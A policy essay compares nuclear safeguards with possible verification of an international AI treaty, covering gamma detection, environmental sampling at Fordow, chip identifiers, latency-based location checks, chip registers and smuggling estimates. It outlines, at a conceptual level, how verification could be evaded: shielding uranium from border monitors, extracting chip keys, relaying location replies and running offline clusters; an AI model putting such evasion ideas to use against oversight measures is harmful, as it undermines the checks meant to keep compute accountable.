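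Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at energies that depend only on the isotope. Uranium-235 emits most strongly at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and plutonium-239 emits some of its gamma rays at 414 keV. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can therefore identify the isotope.

The same detector can measure enrichment. Uranium metal absorbs its own 186 keV rays so strongly that nearly all those that escape come from the outer two or three millimetres. The reading from any thicker piece therefore depends on its share of uranium-235 and hardly at all on its size. Uranium enriched to 4% gives a reading about 5.6 times that of natural uranium. Inspectors use this method on uranium inside steel cylinders, after correcting for the steel.

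Plutonium also emits neutrons, which pass through lead easily. They come mostly from plutonium-240, which forms alongside plutonium-239 in a reactor and sometimes splits on its own. A significant quantity of weapons-grade plutonium (8 kg) emits roughly 500,000 neutrons a second.

Highly enriched uranium is much harder to detect. A significant quantity emits only about 50 neutrons a second. It produces about a billion 186 keV gamma rays a second, but in a solid ball of metal more than 99% of them are absorbed before they escape, and a centimetre of lead stops all but about one in a million of the rest. Uranium-238 emits some more penetrating rays, but not many. Even without lead, a one-square-metre detector 100 metres away would register fewer than ten of the 186 keV rays a second, while natural background would produce thousands of gamma-ray counts a second.

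Border monitors can therefore miss uranium, and radiation is good evidence mainly for an inspector standing next to the material. In 2002 and again in 2003, ABC News shipped a 6.8 kg cylinder of depleted uranium to the United States in a lead-lined pipe, as a harmless stand-in for weapons material. No one at the American ports found it either time.

### From a cloth to an isotope ratio

Enrichment plants work with uranium hexafluoride, a gas that reacts with moisture in the air. When a little of it escapes, for instance while a worker connects a cylinder, it forms solid particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. One milligram of this dust contains some 300 million particles. They settle on floors, pipes and clothing and are very hard to remove completely.

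The IAEA has collected such particles routinely since the mid-1990s, a practice called environmental sampling. It works as follows:

1. An inspector in clean gloves wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square and seals the cloth in plastic bags. The IAEA prepares the cloths in a clean room, because a stray particle from another site could ruin the result.
2. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, checks the cloths for radioactivity. It sends some to laboratories in member states under code numbers, so the analysts don't know which country they come from.
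3. The analysts transfer the particles to a disc and scan it with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms off the surface. A magnet separates the atoms by mass, and a detector counts the uranium-235 and uranium-238 from one particle at a time.
4. The IAEA compares the ratio of the two isotopes with the enrichment level that the state declared.

Measuring particles one at a time matters because an average can hide a highly enriched one. If one particle enriched to 83.7% lies among a thousand of the same size enriched to 5%, the average is 5.08%, which looks like ordinary reactor fuel. The ratios of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in individual particles are hard to confuse. That ratio is 1 to 138 in natural uranium, 1.5 to 1 at 60% enrichment, and about 5 to 1 at 83.7%.

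Cleaning a building doesn't reliably remove the particles that inspectors look for. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA compared them with samples from parts that Pakistan supplied, and in 2005 it concluded that the evidence, on balance, supported this explanation for most of the particles. The laboratories had measured the enrichment correctly, but the agency needed two years to reach this conclusion about the particles' origin.

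### The 83.7% particles at Fordow

Fordow is an Iranian enrichment plant built inside a mountain near Qom. In November 2022 Iran began using it to produce uranium enriched to 60%, and declared that level to the IAEA. On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and found two groups of centrifuges connected in a way substantially different from what Iran had declared. The next day they took environmental samples at the product sampling point. Laboratories found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, not far below the 90% usual for weapons.

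Iran told the IAEA that "unintended fluctuations" in enrichment might have occurred while it was starting up 60% production or replacing a feed cylinder. This is physically plausible. If operators draw off very little product during start-up, the gas circulates for longer and the enrichment at the top of the plant rises above the planned level. In May 2023 the agency reported that the information Iran supplied was not inconsistent with this account and that it had no further questions at that stage.

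The particles proved that some uranium at Fordow had been enriched to 83.7%, but not that anyone had intended it. They also didn't show how much there was, since a few grams of gas can leave as many particles as a few kilograms. Inspectors checked the quantity separately and found no stock above 60%. Even so, particles on a cloth had let them detect an event that Iran had not declared and that had probably ended weeks earlier.

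### What training leaves behind in a chip

Uranium's isotope ratio shows how far someone enriched it. An operator can obscure this by blending highly enriched uranium with natural uranium, which gives the mixture an intermediate ratio. But particles that escaped before the blending keep their original ratio more or less forever.

A chip retains almost nothing of the model it trained. During a training run, the weights pass through memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Without power, the contents disappear within seconds, or minutes if the chip is very cold. If the power stays on, the next job overwrites them. Training does not change the arithmetic circuits.

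Some traces do survive. AI chips have a little permanent memory for settings and error counts, and transistors become slightly slower with years of use. A laboratory might be able to tell a heavily used chip from a new one, but weather forecasting would cause the same wear as training a forbidden model. The server's storage drives may hold copies of the weights, but the operator can erase or remove them before an inspector arrives. (A log of the chip's activity could fill the gap, but the maker or operator would have to set it up in advance.)

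A second-hand AI chip has no traces of its previous owner's models, which limits the earlier comparison with a centrifuge. Iran's second-hand centrifuge parts carried traces of uranium that a previous owner had enriched in another country.

An unplugged chip gives off nothing that would help an inspector detect it. An inspector who opens the box can recognise it, but a radiation monitor at a port can't distinguish it from other electronics. Once chips are running, their power draw may reveal a large data centre, but not which chips are in it.

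An operator with two sites could therefore show inspectors 1,000 chips at one, truck them overnight to the other and show them again. To catch this, inspectors need some way to tell one chip from another. Missiles of the same type also look alike, so the New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave each missile a unique identifier. Baker includes such identifiers among the established methods of nuclear verification. Chips would need them even more, because chips are small, numerous and easy to move.

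### Serial numbers, keys and manufacturing variation

The simplest identifier is a serial number, which manufacturers print on the board and usually store electronically. A match shows only that the object has the same number as an entry in the maker's list, so the check depends on the list being accurate. Anyone with a printer can copy a label, and a dishonest owner can move a genuine label to a broken chip. Stored numbers are harder to change, but a computer can be programmed to report a false one.

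A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. During production, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and issues a certificate linking the chip to a matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip uses its private key to compute an answer from that number, and the inspector uses the public key to verify that the private key produced it. This answer is called a digital signature, but it isn't a physical trace. Recorded answers can't be reused because the inspector picks a new random number each time.

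A correct answer proves that some device with access to the key responded just now, but not that the key is still inside the original chip. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted keys of this kind from up-to-date Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, which the owner of a smuggled chip also has. Anyone who stole the chip maker's master key, or persuaded the maker to issue extra certificates, could also create convincing identities for chips that don't exist.

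The third option, which engineers call a physical unclonable function, relies on random variation in manufacturing and comes closest to a natural signature. When certain memory cells receive power, each settles on 0 or 1 according to tiny differences between its transistors that no factory can control. Most cells settle the same way every time. With 1,000 cells, two readings of the same chip might differ in 50 to 100 of them, while readings of two different chips differ in about 500, so inspectors could hardly confuse the two cases.

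A match proves that the chip is one somebody measured earlier. The method therefore depends on a trusted measurement before the chip leaves the factory, and on a design that lets inspectors take the reading. If the fab never measures a chip, inspectors have nothing to compare its unique pattern with. The word "unclonable" is also too strong. In 2013, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin used a focused ion beam to copy the pattern of one memory onto another chip. That takes a well-equipped laboratory and a lot of work for each chip, so it is more of a worry with a few hundred chips than with a hundred thousand.

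All three identifiers can help inspectors establish which chip they are looking at, but none provides any information about what the chip has done.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip with a working key can also provide evidence of where it is. GPS is a poor way to get this evidence because its signals can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that researchers have built equipment that does this for about $200. In another test, a team from the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. GPS also works badly inside data centres, where metal and electrical interference block the signal.

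The more promising method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the random number and times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds.

If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Measurements from several servers each give a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

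A chip's owner can delay its answer to a server but can't make the answer travel faster than light, so a timing check can prove that the chip is close to the server but not that it is far away. As Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a quick answer from a chip that should be in Malaysia lets officials rule out more distant places. The shortest distance from Kuala Lumpur to China is roughly 1,900 km, so to rule out China, a server in Kuala Lumpur needs an answer within about 19 milliseconds. A chip in the same city can normally answer well within that time. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the technique on H100s.

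Borders make it harder. The distances below are IAPS's, and the times are the longest round trips that would still rule out the second city for a server in the first:

| Cities | Distance | Limit for fibre | Limit for light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk (Poland) and Kaliningrad (Russia) | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao (China) | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

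The vacuum limit matters because radio and satellite signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre. Nobody can beat that limit, but many honest owners would fail a test based on it, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of data sent from Moscow to New York through Stockholm and Munich, which travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. After some experiments with real delays, the paper estimates that a strict vacuum rule might fail to confirm more than half of legitimate chips.

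Engineers can make the test more practical by calibrating it to normal traffic. An unsigned implementation plan that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how. The servers, whose positions are known, first measure how long signals take to travel between them, which gives a curve for converting delay into distance. They then ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply. The plan cites tests with 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States, which located machines to within about 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not to reliably separate neighbouring data centres.

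Cheats could exploit the calibration. Suppose signals in a region normally cover 100 km per millisecond because of detours and congestion. A smuggler with a private, nearly straight cable could put a chip 1,800 km away and get a one-way time of 9 milliseconds, from which the servers would calculate a distance of 900 km. Leasing such a cable is expensive and might attract attention. The unsigned plan considers this a practical limit on the attack, and it probably is for a smuggling ring, but it wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a government that owns the national telephone network.

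Extracting the key is a more serious threat. If the key is still in the chip, an owner who relays messages through a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to the chip in China will add about 19 milliseconds and fail the test. If the owner has copied the key into the cheap computer, that computer can answer quickly and correctly while the chip runs somewhere else. Most AI chips also need an ordinary processor in the same server to help handle the exchange, so designers have to make sure that this processor can pass on the chip's answers but not produce them.

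IAPS expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which seems cheap for a tool that would catch careless smugglers. But the paper distinguishes companies that fear being caught from states that will spend heavily and don't mind discovery, and it associates treaty verification with the second group. It also acknowledges that technically advanced opponents can still manipulate delay checks. Success against smugglers would therefore be weak evidence that the system could police a treaty between major powers.

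### Chip-location law and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking to enforce export controls. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

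The act is less demanding than its reputation suggests. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Data centre inspections, company statements and delay checks could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and that the commerce secretary may waive some of the rules.

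*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. At Fordow, inspectors discovered the altered centrifuge connections on an unannounced visit.

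The feasibility of delay checks has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster in private that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account fairly believable.

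Nvidia's tool is called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 as a free service for monitoring chips. The customer installs a small program that collects data such as temperature, power and errors. The chip then signs a description of its own configuration with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service compares the description with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so owners of H100s can use only the monitoring.

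The tool was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which reported the change, also notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips and that its staff would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

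A hundred thousand is a small fraction of the millions of AI chips Nvidia sells each year, and as Voltgrid News points out, no outsider has verified the figure. Nvidia also hasn't given a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for refusing. But it has considerable influence over buyers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at one reseller said his firm would adopt the software without hesitation if it helped customers get approval for chips.

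Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking can't work at scale and would reveal little if it did. Nvidia's rollout has weakened the first claim, but the second is stronger. Knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show whether it is serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### Chips that nobody presents or connects

The American government trusts American chipmakers more than it trusts foreign buyers, which helps export enforcement but would not help a treaty, because China has less reason to trust those companies. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, though Nvidia denies that there are any. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips, since Huawei would create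 the keys and issue the certificates. Rival governments can each measure the same uranium particle in their own laboratories, without needing a company to vouch for the result.

Inspectors could rely less on the maker by watching it install the keys, or by measuring manufacturing variation themselves at the factory. Baker expects that checking whether built-in mechanisms are present and intact would also require inspections. All of this needs the maker's cooperation before the chip is sold, and a state that makes chips in secret can leave the identifiers out.

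Even a perfect identifier would help only when an owner presents the chip to an inspector or connects it to a network. Chips in a training cluster have to communicate with each other, but they don't need the internet, because staff can bring the data in on drives. A hidden cluster could therefore run without ever responding to a landmark server. A chip that stops responding may also be broken, in storage or behind a firewall, so the lack of a response would be weak evidence of a hidden cluster. Inspectors would notice that a chip was missing only if they already had a record of it.

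## Counting chips and counting nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors find missing material by keeping a ledger and comparing it with what is physically there. Chips should be easier to account for because inspectors could simply count them, whereas they have to weigh and sample uranium powder or plutonium solution, which introduces errors. But nobody has ever created a worldwide ledger of chips, and the most detailed public estimate of the number smuggled into China has a range more than a million chips wide.

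### The material balance

The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets out the basic calculation. The operator of a nuclear site divides it into areas and takes stock of each one at intervals, often once a year. For each area,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The first three terms on the right give the amount that should be there. The last term is the amount the operator finds, which inspectors then verify. Receipts include anything that adds to the stock, such as plutonium formed in a reactor, and shipments include anything that reduces it, such as measured waste. Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends it with 548 kg. It should hold 550 kg, so 2 kg are unaccounted for.

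The result can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material. In a written answer in Hansard (2004), a British minister attributed such differences mainly to the limits of measuring techniques.

According to the glossary, the figure should be zero in areas where everything comes in whole items, such as finished fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigating. In areas where the plant handles powder, liquid or gas, inspectors expect a figure other than zero even if nobody has taken anything.

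### Measurement error at a large plant

The IAEA's standard values for this error date from operating experience in the 1970s. Each is a standard deviation, given as a percentage of the material involved:

| Type of plant or store | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Scrap storage | 4% |
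| Waste storage | 25% |

Even one per cent is a lot of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

A thief could take even more without setting off an alarm. Even without theft, a plant would show a gap of more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about one year out of three. To limit false alarms to about one every 20 years, inspectors have to set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A thief would then have to take about 263 kg in a year, more than 30 significant quantities, before the alarm had a 95% chance of going off.

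Inspectors can detect smaller losses by closing the accounts more often. In one month the plant would separate about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than one significant quantity. But someone who took 5 kg every month would have 60 kg after a year, and each monthly balance would look normal. Adding up the monthly balances helps only partly, because a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every time. At large plants, inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and a continuous presence.

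Such gaps occur in practice. In 2005 the accounts of the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield showed about 30 kg of plutonium missing. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called this an accounting matter within international standards and saw no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. In 2003 Japan acknowledged a larger gap. OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium* reports that a plant north-east of Tokyo had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, about 3% less than its estimated production. Experts found this gap surprisingly large. Theft is unlikely in either case, but the accounts alone couldn't rule it out.

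### How many chips inspectors would have to check

AI chips belong with the fuel assemblies. They don't evaporate or stick to the inside of a pipe, so a ledger of chips should balance to exactly zero. (Model weights can't go into such a ledger at all, because copying a file leaves the original where it was.)

Inspectors wouldn't need to count every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the list is missing, and inspectors pick chips from the list at random and ask to see them. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a chip that is present. The probability that s picks in a row all turn out to be present is (1 − f)^s, so

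probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of chips, so 300 checks work equally well for a stock of 100,000 chips and one of 20 million.

The drawback is that 1% of a large stock is a lot of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by a research institute that tracks computing power, implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If we treat each of these as one chip, inspectors would need the following number of checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap:

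| Chips missing out of 22 million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 220,000 (1%) | About 300 |
| 22,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | About 66,000 |
| 100 | About 660,000 |

Random checks can therefore detect the loss of a large cluster with few inspections, but they need many to detect the loss of a small one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites, a limit far too low to police by sampling from a world list.

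Baker made a similar calculation with deliberately pessimistic numbers. Inspectors would need 58,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting that 100,000 chips were missing from a stock of 2.5 billion, and 580,000 checks if only 10,000 were missing. He estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year when it verifies stocks, so even his worst case is only about four times as much work. With today's stock, about 5,000 checks would give the same chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips. The work of counting is therefore not a serious objection to a chip treaty, at least for large violations.

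The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick, and that inspectors can tell the right chip from a substitute by its serial number or key. It also assumes that the list is complete, because inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't on it.

If honest mistakes, such as mistyping a number or throwing away a broken board, made 1% of the entries wrong, inspectors making 300 checks would find about three discrepancies even in a country that followed the rules. They would have to deal with clerical error instead of the measurement error found in nuclear accounting. Clerical error is easier to resolve, since an operator can often clear up a wrong entry by producing the chip.

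### Registers, seals and gates

A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a simple register of AI chips. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already give each chip a unique number. A government or international agency would record the number and the owner, update the entry at every sale, and note when a chip was damaged or retired.

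The essay compares this with the registers that exist for cars, shares and fissile material. The comparison with cars is slightly too favourable, because police can see whether a car on the road has number plates, whereas a chip operates in a locked building. The essay calls the wider programme "more of a vision than a template".

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would keep a list of AI chips accurate. They would locate the chips at a starting date, count them, and install cameras to check that none left the building. This needs access but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

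Much of Baker's scheme is meant to stop operators from hiding missing chips or making excuses for them. An operator who can't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before, so Baker suggests a minimum time between a chip's arrival and its departure. Staff might carry chips from one room to another ahead of the count, so inspectors would watch the exits. An operator might also report chips as scrapped but sell them. To prevent this, inspectors would watch the chips being destroyed, or the owner would have to store old chips until they were obsolete.

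He would also put monitors at the gates of chip factories, which would help with undeclared output. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors kept constant watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspectors were looking for missile-sized objects, but an AI chip on its board fits in one hand, so monitors at a chip factory would have to search bags and parcels as airport staff do.

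Seals would save inspectors a lot of counting. When a reactor runs for 18 months without refuelling, the IAEA can leave the fuel in the sealed core out of its yearly check. Inspectors could seal a cabinet of chips in the same way and recount it only if someone had broken the seal. But technicians open server cabinets to replace failed parts, whereas nobody opens a running reactor, so inspectors would have to attend repairs or accept a steady flow of broken seals.

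### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

One method of estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China starts with reported cases. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 allegedly diverted or missing chips, with computing power equal to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of that computing power. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

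The size of that increase depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote in the same report gives 10% to 60%). It based these numbers partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but only loosely connected to chips. This assumption accounts for much of the uncertainty. The method gives a median of 530,000, which corresponds to about 130,000 detected at a rate of 25%. With the same 130,000 detected, the total would be 1.3 million at a rate of 10% and about 170,000 at a rate of 80%.

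The other method starts from sales in China, where selling the banned chips isn't illegal and journalists have interviewed dealers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. For 2025 it assumes between 20 and 200 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

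The two methods agree quite well, but this is only limited reassurance, because both draw on some of the same news reports and their ranges are so wide that a clear disagreement was never likely. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, since both build on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The true number is probably in the hundreds of thousands, and the evidence doesn't support much more precision.

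Megaspeed, one of the two big cases, shows how a material balance would work for chips. It is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023, with data centres in Malaysia. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37%, unaccounted for. Seven random checks against the import records would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

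Nobody has proved that the 50,000 chips went to China. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at an uncounted site, and the two totals may not refer to the same date. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have reached China. The other big case is also an allegation. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but in the indictment they explicitly describe only $510 million worth as having arrived in China.

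Epoch AI's interval runs from about 1.3% to 7% of the world's stock of AI chips. The plutonium gap at the Japanese plant was 3%. So although chips are far easier to count than plutonium, the world currently tracks them no better than the plant tracked its plutonium.

Supporters of a chip treaty can fairly reply that export controls never included a register or regular inspections. American officials check some foreign buyers, but no agency keeps a running balance of chips. Under a system like nuclear safeguards, Megaspeed would have had to explain its gap at the first stocktaking. The smuggling figures therefore show what happens without accounting, but provide little evidence of how well accounting would work.

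A treaty would also change who is hiding chips from whom. Smugglers have to deceive American officials, but not necessarily Chinese ones. If China joined, it could order its companies to declare their smuggled chips, and many of the 660,000 might appear on the list at once. Other governments would still have trouble checking the declaration. If the true number were 1.6 million, China could declare 290,000 and keep the rest secret, and the declared figure would still fall within Epoch AI's interval.

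### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Even a good register depends on the state letting inspectors in. Before June 2025, the IAEA visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel, and then the United States, began bombing the sites that month. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Shafaq News reports the agency's warning that Iran's unverified uranium would be enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 440.9 kg would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds, although Iran has to divide it among small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction.

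Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a report of 13 November 2026 in which the IAEA says it lost "continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium more than a year ago. The phrase refers to the unbroken record that visits, seals and cameras provide. The agency also can't verify 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, and it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling on 19 November.

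Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) highlights a further worry, a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 and that inspectors have never seen. They had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency used to report the amount of highly enriched stock to the nearest 100 grams, but in June 2026 Grossi could cite only a "widespread impression" that the stock was still nearby.

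Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again, and it accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Whatever the merits of these complaints, governments would remember them if asked for the location of every AI chip. A chip register is also a list of targets, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would expressly allow members to attack AI hardware as a last resort.

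The nuclear accounts are still of some use after such a break. If inspectors return, they will know how much uranium to look for, although the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it.

### Chips sold before the ledger opens

The material balance used in nuclear accounting begins with an opening stock. A new chip register would lack that figure because manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips, many of which have since changed hands.

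When North Korea made its first declaration to the IAEA in 1992, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so chemists can work out when someone last purified it. The agency's samples pointed to several operations over several years, so inspectors knew that the declaration was wrong, though not how much plutonium was missing. Examining an old AI chip gives inspectors no comparable way to test a first declaration, because nothing in the chip shows how many others its owner bought.

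The best substitute is the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose they show that companies have sold 22 million chips, inspectors find 21 million, and owners report scrapping 500,000, which leaves a gap of 500,000. But owners never had to record what they scrapped. If their reports were off by 200,000 in either direction, the true gap could be 300,000 or 700,000. Even the lower figure is large, since a hundred H100s could within a year exceed the training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues.

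Chips already in private hands also weaken Baker's argument that his scheme would be highly reliable. He reasons that a hidden chip must have come from secret production or left a declared location, and he proposes several ways to detect each. A chip whose owner never declared it at the start fits neither description. To find such chips, his scheme would depend on its other measures, such as satellites, informants and inspections of suspicious sites.

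Scher and colleagues propose that each government find the clusters on its own territory and that the others check that it hasn't missed or hidden any. The governments would combine information from sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues want them to start gathering it before there is an agreement. Members could also request inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours.

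The draft would normally limit these inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which is very few for a country with thousands of possible sites. Each inspection would also need the consensus of an executive council whose founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Missing chips would become somewhat less of a problem over time, because new chips would go onto the register as they left the factory, while old ones would break or become outdated. (Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of 700 million years.) If the world's stock doubled after the register opened and no more chips went missing, an opening gap of 3% would shrink to 1.5%. But a treaty to slow AI might well slow chip production too, which would keep old chips useful for longer. Until the missing chips wore out, inspectors would have to find them in some other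 way, for instance by the electricity they use.

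## What an AI data centre reveals from outside

AI chips use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the building has to remove. The extreme case is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Colossus 2*, an entry in Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres, put the site's IT power (the electricity available to the computing equipment) at about 946 MW in August 2026. By late November, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW, more than 6,000 times the power draw of Habib's small centrifuge plant.

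A site that large would be hard to overlook, but a 10 MW site is far less conspicuous, and a 0.1 MW site looks much like any other air-conditioned building. Outsiders have become fairly good at measuring large data centres at known addresses, but there is little published evidence on how well they could find one without being told about it.

### Construction

Construction is the easiest trace to follow. Stargate Abilene, a data centre for OpenAI in Texas, needs more land than 450 football pitches, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten metres wide, can show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images with pixels of 50 cm or less also show the equipment around the buildings, but a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand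 dollars.

A series of satellite images lets an analyst date each stage of construction and check the owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used this method on a planned 100 MW site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel looked nearly complete only in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

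Images taken in the few months before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which gives a rough idea of how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

### Electricity supply

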